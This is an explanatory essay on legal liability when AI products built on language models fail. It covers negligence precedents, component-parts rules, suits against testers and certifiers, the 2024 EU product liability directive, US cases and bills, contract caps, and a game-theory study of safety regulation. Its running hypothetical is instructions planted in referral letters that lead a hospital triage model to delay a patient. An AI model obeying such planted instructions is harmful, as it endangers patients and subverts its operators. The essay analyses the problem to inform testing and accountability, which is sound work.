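The dissenting judge noted that the same supplier had sold Buick 80,000 wheels, and none had proved defective before the accident. By the 3/n rule, that record gives an upper bound of about one bad wheel in 27,000, or one car in 6,700. But Buick had left all the testing to the supplier, so the record could include only defects discovered some other way. Cardozo also thought the duty to inspect grows with the danger, and this car was designed to travel at 50 miles an hour.

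Relying on a supplier can still be reasonable. Cardozo distinguished an earlier case in which an employer had bought a tool for a worker to use. The employer wasn't in the business of making tools, so it could properly rely on the toolmaker's skill. A hospital that buys triage software is much like that employer, while the firm that builds the software is closer to Buick.

The opinion also discusses a steam boiler that exploded after the buyer had tested it. The manufacturer knew that its own test would not be the last, which reduced the care it owed to other people. A model developer that tells its customers to run their own security tests could make a similar argument. The court left open whether an injured person could sue the maker of a component.

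No court has settled what "ordinary and simple tests" means for a product built on a language model. Planting instructions in a few dozen sample referral letters would probably qualify, since it costs little and the method is well known. Running a swarm of 16 attacking agents probably wouldn't qualify. Showing that its competitors also rely on developers' tests may not protect the firm. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for losses in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive warnings, even though most owners didn't supply radios.

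Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later proposed that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that testing for planted instructions and making the resulting repairs would cost $20,000 and prevent a 1% chance of a $3 million injury. The expected saving is $30,000, so the firm should run the test. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected saving would be only $15,000, and the formula would not require the test. The answer depends on the probability that an untested attack succeeds, which the firm doesn't know. Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but they weigh the same considerations.

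### The American component-parts rule

Since the 1960s, most American states have also applied strict liability, which makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product even if the seller was careful. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), California's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a finished car is strictly liable even when the defect came from another company's component.

The supplier may be liable as well. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law that many courts follow, makes a component supplier liable in two situations:

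- the component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm;
- the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The supplier of a sound component generally isn't responsible for a badly designed product. If a company lets a chatbot make payments without any further check, the model's developer can argue that the company created the danger.

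It is harder to say whether a model is defective because it obeys planted instructions. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. A claimant could point to a competing model that resisted far more attacks. The developer could shift attention to the company's design by replying that the model was never meant to be the only safeguard and that a check in ordinary code would have prevented the harm.

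The developer's liability also depends on its involvement in the product. Building a component to a customer's specifications doesn't count as substantial participation under the Restatement. A developer whose engineers helped the firm choose the model's tools and permissions would be more exposed to liability than one that only sold access through a programming interface.

### Can anyone sue the tester?

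Someone who tests or endorses a product usually isn't its seller, so strict liability doesn't apply. Claims against testers normally require proof of carelessness.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that *Good Housekeeping* magazine had endorsed with its seal. She alleged that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had not tested the shoes or had tested them carelessly. A California appeals court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a false statement made without reasonable grounds for believing it. But it rejected strict liability, partly because the seal applied to the general design and materials, and Hearst had no control over faults in an individual pair.

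A tester can also be liable for careless work without making a false statement to the victim. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers anyone who takes on a service for a client and should recognise that it is necessary to protect third parties. If they do the work carelessly, they may be liable for physical harm if this increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty the client owed to the victim, or if the client or victim relied on their work. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware applied this principle and refused to dismiss a claim against Underwriters' Laboratories before trial. Underwriters' Laboratories had tested and approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded.

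Both rulings only let a case continue. Neither established that the tester had been careless, and neither dealt with attacks that the tester had never agreed to try. A red team hired to look for jailbreaks could argue that it never agreed to look for prompt injections. That argument would probably be strong if the team had listed the exclusions in its report, and weaker if it had simply called the product secure.

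A company that loses money but suffers no physical harm would more likely rely on section 552 of the same Restatement, which covers carelessly supplied business information. It protects only a limited group of people, whom the supplier either intended to guide or knew would get the information from the recipient. A customer who receives a red-team report under contract fits this description better than someone who reads a public system card.

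Certifiers can make similar arguments about the scope of their work under European law. In 2008, Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants that their French manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone. The manufacturer became insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. TÜV, a German certification body, had audited the manufacturer's quality system, and Schmitt argued that it would have discovered the fraud by inspecting delivery notes and invoices.

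In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty under the medical-device directive then in force to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also found that certification exists to protect patients, and left the conditions for compensation to national law. German courts rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in a case brought by other women.

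The ruling suggests that warning signs matter for AI auditors, including the verifiers that California will designate under SB 813. If an auditor hired to check jailbreak tests sees a report of successful prompt injections and ignores it, that choice may be hard to defend. But the ruling concerned one medical-device directive, so applying it to AI audits is a prediction.

### The new European rules

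The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. No court has interpreted the directive yet.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. According to its recitals, which explain the articles, this applies whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A language model inside a product can be a component even if it runs on the developer's servers.

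If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim from the product's manufacturer, the component's manufacturer, or both. Each may have to pay the full amount. A component manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. A developer could use this defence if the hospital firm had given the developer's model access to records that the task didn't require.

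The directive doesn't cover non-commercial open-source software. If a firm builds such software into a commercial product, the firm can be liable for the software's defects, but the software's author can't. Under the recitals, software counts as commercial if a company supplies it in exchange for money, or for personal data used beyond improving the software. Courts would still have to decide how this applies to a large company that gives away an open-weight model and profits in other ways.

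Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. If an attack changed the queue and a patient was treated too late, the patient could claim for the resulting injury. Privacy infringements alone aren't covered, so a patient whose records leaked would need to claim under another law, such as the EU's data-protection rules.

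The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
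- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. Once the AI Act's security duties for high-risk systems apply, breaking them could trigger the presumption based on safety rules. Until then, a claimant would have to rely on other safety laws, such as those on medical devices.

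These rules could bring unpublished red-team results into court, with protection for trade secrets, but they mainly help the injured person. A firm sued without the developer may still struggle to get the developer's records, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

### A known attack that nobody tested

Under the directive, a firm can't avoid liability by showing that it never tested an attack family or that the developer's tests looked good. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, a security vulnerability can make a product defective, and an attacker's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

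A manufacturer's main defence is to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the manufacturer itself knew. If researchers had already published an attack family and a way to test for it, the manufacturer would find it very hard to use this defence, even if neither it nor the developer had tried the attack.

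The table applies these rules to planted instructions that delay a patient's treatment. The middle column lists what follows from the directive's text, and the last column lists questions courts would still have to answer.

| When the attack became known | What the directive provides | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, but nobody tested the product against it | The missing test is no defence | Whether the product was less safe than the public was entitled to expect |
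| After launch, while the firm could still update the product | The firm can't rely on the defect having appeared after launch if the cause was a missing safety update within its control | How soon the firm had to provide an update |
| Only when it caused the harm | The firm may escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect | Whether earlier research on similar attacks had already revealed it |

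Liability isn't automatic, even for a known attack. The public may not be entitled to expect a model that resists every attack, and a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. But a court would assess the whole product, not only the model. Even if no available model reliably ignores planted instructions, the firm could have required a doctor's approval before the model changed the queue.

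For an unknown attack, much depends on how the court describes the defect. The developer or firm would call it a weakness to one disguise that nobody had seen before, while the patient would call it a tendency to obey instructions hidden in documents, which researchers have known about for years. On the patient's description, a new attack family would often be a new way of exploiting an old defect, and the defence would fail. The directive's text doesn't settle which description is right. Member states can also remove this defence, for example for certain types of product, if they meet its conditions.

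A statement of scope offers only limited protection against liability. Listing the attacks that a red team excluded makes the report more accurate, which should help against a misrepresentation claim. But according to the recitals, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. A warning that "we did not test planted instructions" may help a buyer decide what to test, but it doesn't protect the buyer's patients.

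Another factor under the directive is whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm doesn't go off. A company that sells a prompt-injection filter as a separate product could therefore face a claim if the filter fails to stop an attack, in addition to any claim against the developer of the model it protects.

### American lawsuits and bills about AI

American courts have only begun to apply these rules to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother continue her lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let a claim proceed against Google for allegedly supplying a component. The ruling assumed that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January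 2026. The ruling is therefore evidence that a model's developer can face a component-parts claim, but not that such a claim would succeed at trial.

Legislators have begun to answer some of these questions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them.

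Texas has a defence that refers to red teaming. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) prohibits certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm or crime. A defendant isn't liable if it discovers its violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". It also isn't liable if someone else uses its system in a prohibited way.

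This defence applies only to lawsuits by the state's attorney general, who can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured, and more for one that continues. The chapter gives injured people no right to sue and doesn't extend the defence to their claims under other laws. A firm that finds a weakness by testing might therefore avoid a state penalty but still face a negligence claim based on the same test report.

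The defence may also matter little in practice, because most of the prohibitions on companies require intent. A firm whose chatbot encourages self-harm only after a stranger jailbreaks it would probably not have violated the chapter. The attorney general must also give companies 60 days to cure a violation before suing. As written, the red-team defence requires the company to have discovered the violation, but not to have fixed it. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, note that the law prohibits only a few intentional harms but expands the state's powers to investigate, which include asking a company for its system's performance metrics and any known limitations.

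### What contracts can change

Software suppliers often provide their products "as is" and limit their liability by contract to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Courts usually enforce such limits between businesses, but exceptions, such as for fraud, vary by jurisdiction.

These terms generally don't bind an injured person who never agreed to them. The European Union's directive prohibits contract terms that limit a company's liability to an injured person. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third)* takes a similar position on claims for personal injury from new products. A liability cap mostly determines how the companies divide the loss.

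Suppose the hospital firm pays the developer €40,000 a year, and a court orders the firm to pay a patient €1.5 million. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the firm can recover at most €40,000, less than 3% of the award. If the patient sues the developer instead, the cap doesn't apply. But the developer may then try to recover the money from the firm, especially if the firm promised to cover claims arising from its own product.

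It isn't entirely clear whether such a cap would be valid in Europe. The directive lets a company that has compensated the victim seek repayment from others who are liable, in line with national law. It also expressly lets very small software suppliers have a customer waive that right against them by contract. The company could argue that this exception would be unnecessary if every supplier could already exclude such claims. The developer would reply that national law has always allowed businesses to divide losses by contract. That reply seems plausible, so the company can't safely assume that the cap is invalid.

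The firm could negotiate for terms more useful than a general promise of security. The developer could disclose the full scope of its red-team tests, warrant that it carried them out as reported, and promise to notify the firm of new weaknesses within a few days. It could also accept a higher liability cap for weaknesses it knew about and concealed. A firm that can't get these terms needs insurance or a product that can do less damage.

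### Would liability lead to more testing?

Supporters of liability argue that companies test more when they have to pay for harm caused by weaknesses they miss. Critics reply that test results can become evidence against the company that produced them. In an American lawsuit, the claimant can usually demand internal documents before trial. A report of a serious weakness that the company never fixed could support a claim for punitive damages, so the company might have been better off not testing.

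Both predictions can be right, depending on the liability rule. Suppose an untested attack has a 4% chance of causing €1 million of harm, and the firm could reduce this to 1% by spending €20,000 on testing and repairs. Under no-fault liability, testing and repairs would cut the firm's expected damages from €40,000 to €10,000, for a net saving of €10,000. But if the firm had to pay only for weaknesses it knew about, it would save €20,000 by not testing.

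No-fault liability can also fail to encourage testing if the firm can't afford the damages. If the firm had assets of €300,000, it could lose no more than that. Testing would reduce its expected loss from €12,000 to €3,000, a saving of €9,000, but would cost €20,000. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged less for products that had passed relevant tests. Making the developer jointly liable could also help by giving it a reason to check what its customers build.

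These examples suggest that ignorance should not be a defence, and that a company should not be worse off for testing and repairing its product. European no-fault liability satisfies the first principle better than a rule based on actual knowledge would. The Texas defence addresses the second, but only for state penalties.

It also matters which company bears the duty. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to examine what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the downstream company but not for the developer. In their simplest model, the developer first builds a model with safety a, and the company then raises it to b. Revenue equals b, so customers pay more for safer products. The developer's investment costs a² and the company's costs (b − a)². If they share the revenue equally, the developer earns

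b/2 − a²,

and the company earns

b/2 − (b − a)².

Without regulation, the developer and the company each add 0.25 of safety, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires the company's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below that total, the developer knows that the company must meet the requirement whatever the developer does, so the developer stops investing in safety. The company then does all the safety work and barely makes a profit.

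| Regulation | Safety built by the developer | Safety of the finished product | Developer's profit | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

(The minimums come from examples by Laufer and colleagues. The other figures follow from their formulas with an equal split of revenue.)

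Laufer and colleagues proved that in this type of model, whenever a fixed split gives both companies part of the revenue, some weak safety minimum will backfire. The effect is larger when the developer gets a larger share. A minimum at or above the safety level the companies would choose without regulation can't backfire in this way. Regulating both companies can make both better off, because each can then count on the other to invest. Without regulation, the other company would be tempted to cut its investment after the developer had invested.

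The model leaves out victims, lawsuits, attackers and tests, all of which matter for liability. In the model, customers reward safety, companies always comply, and safety is a single number that both companies can observe. In practice, a firm that buys a language model can't observe how well it resists an untested attack family, so the firm doesn't know how much safety it has to add. Laufer and colleagues supported their results with proofs and simulations, not data from real companies.

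The model points to a risk in contracts that leave nearly all liability with the downstream company. A developer whose losses are capped at a year's fees has less reason to pay for wider red teaming, much like the developer in the model when only the company faces a minimum. The European directive reduces this risk by letting injured people sue the developer directly if they can show that the AI model itself was defective. The directive doesn't apply until December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the threat of such claims will make developers test more attack families.
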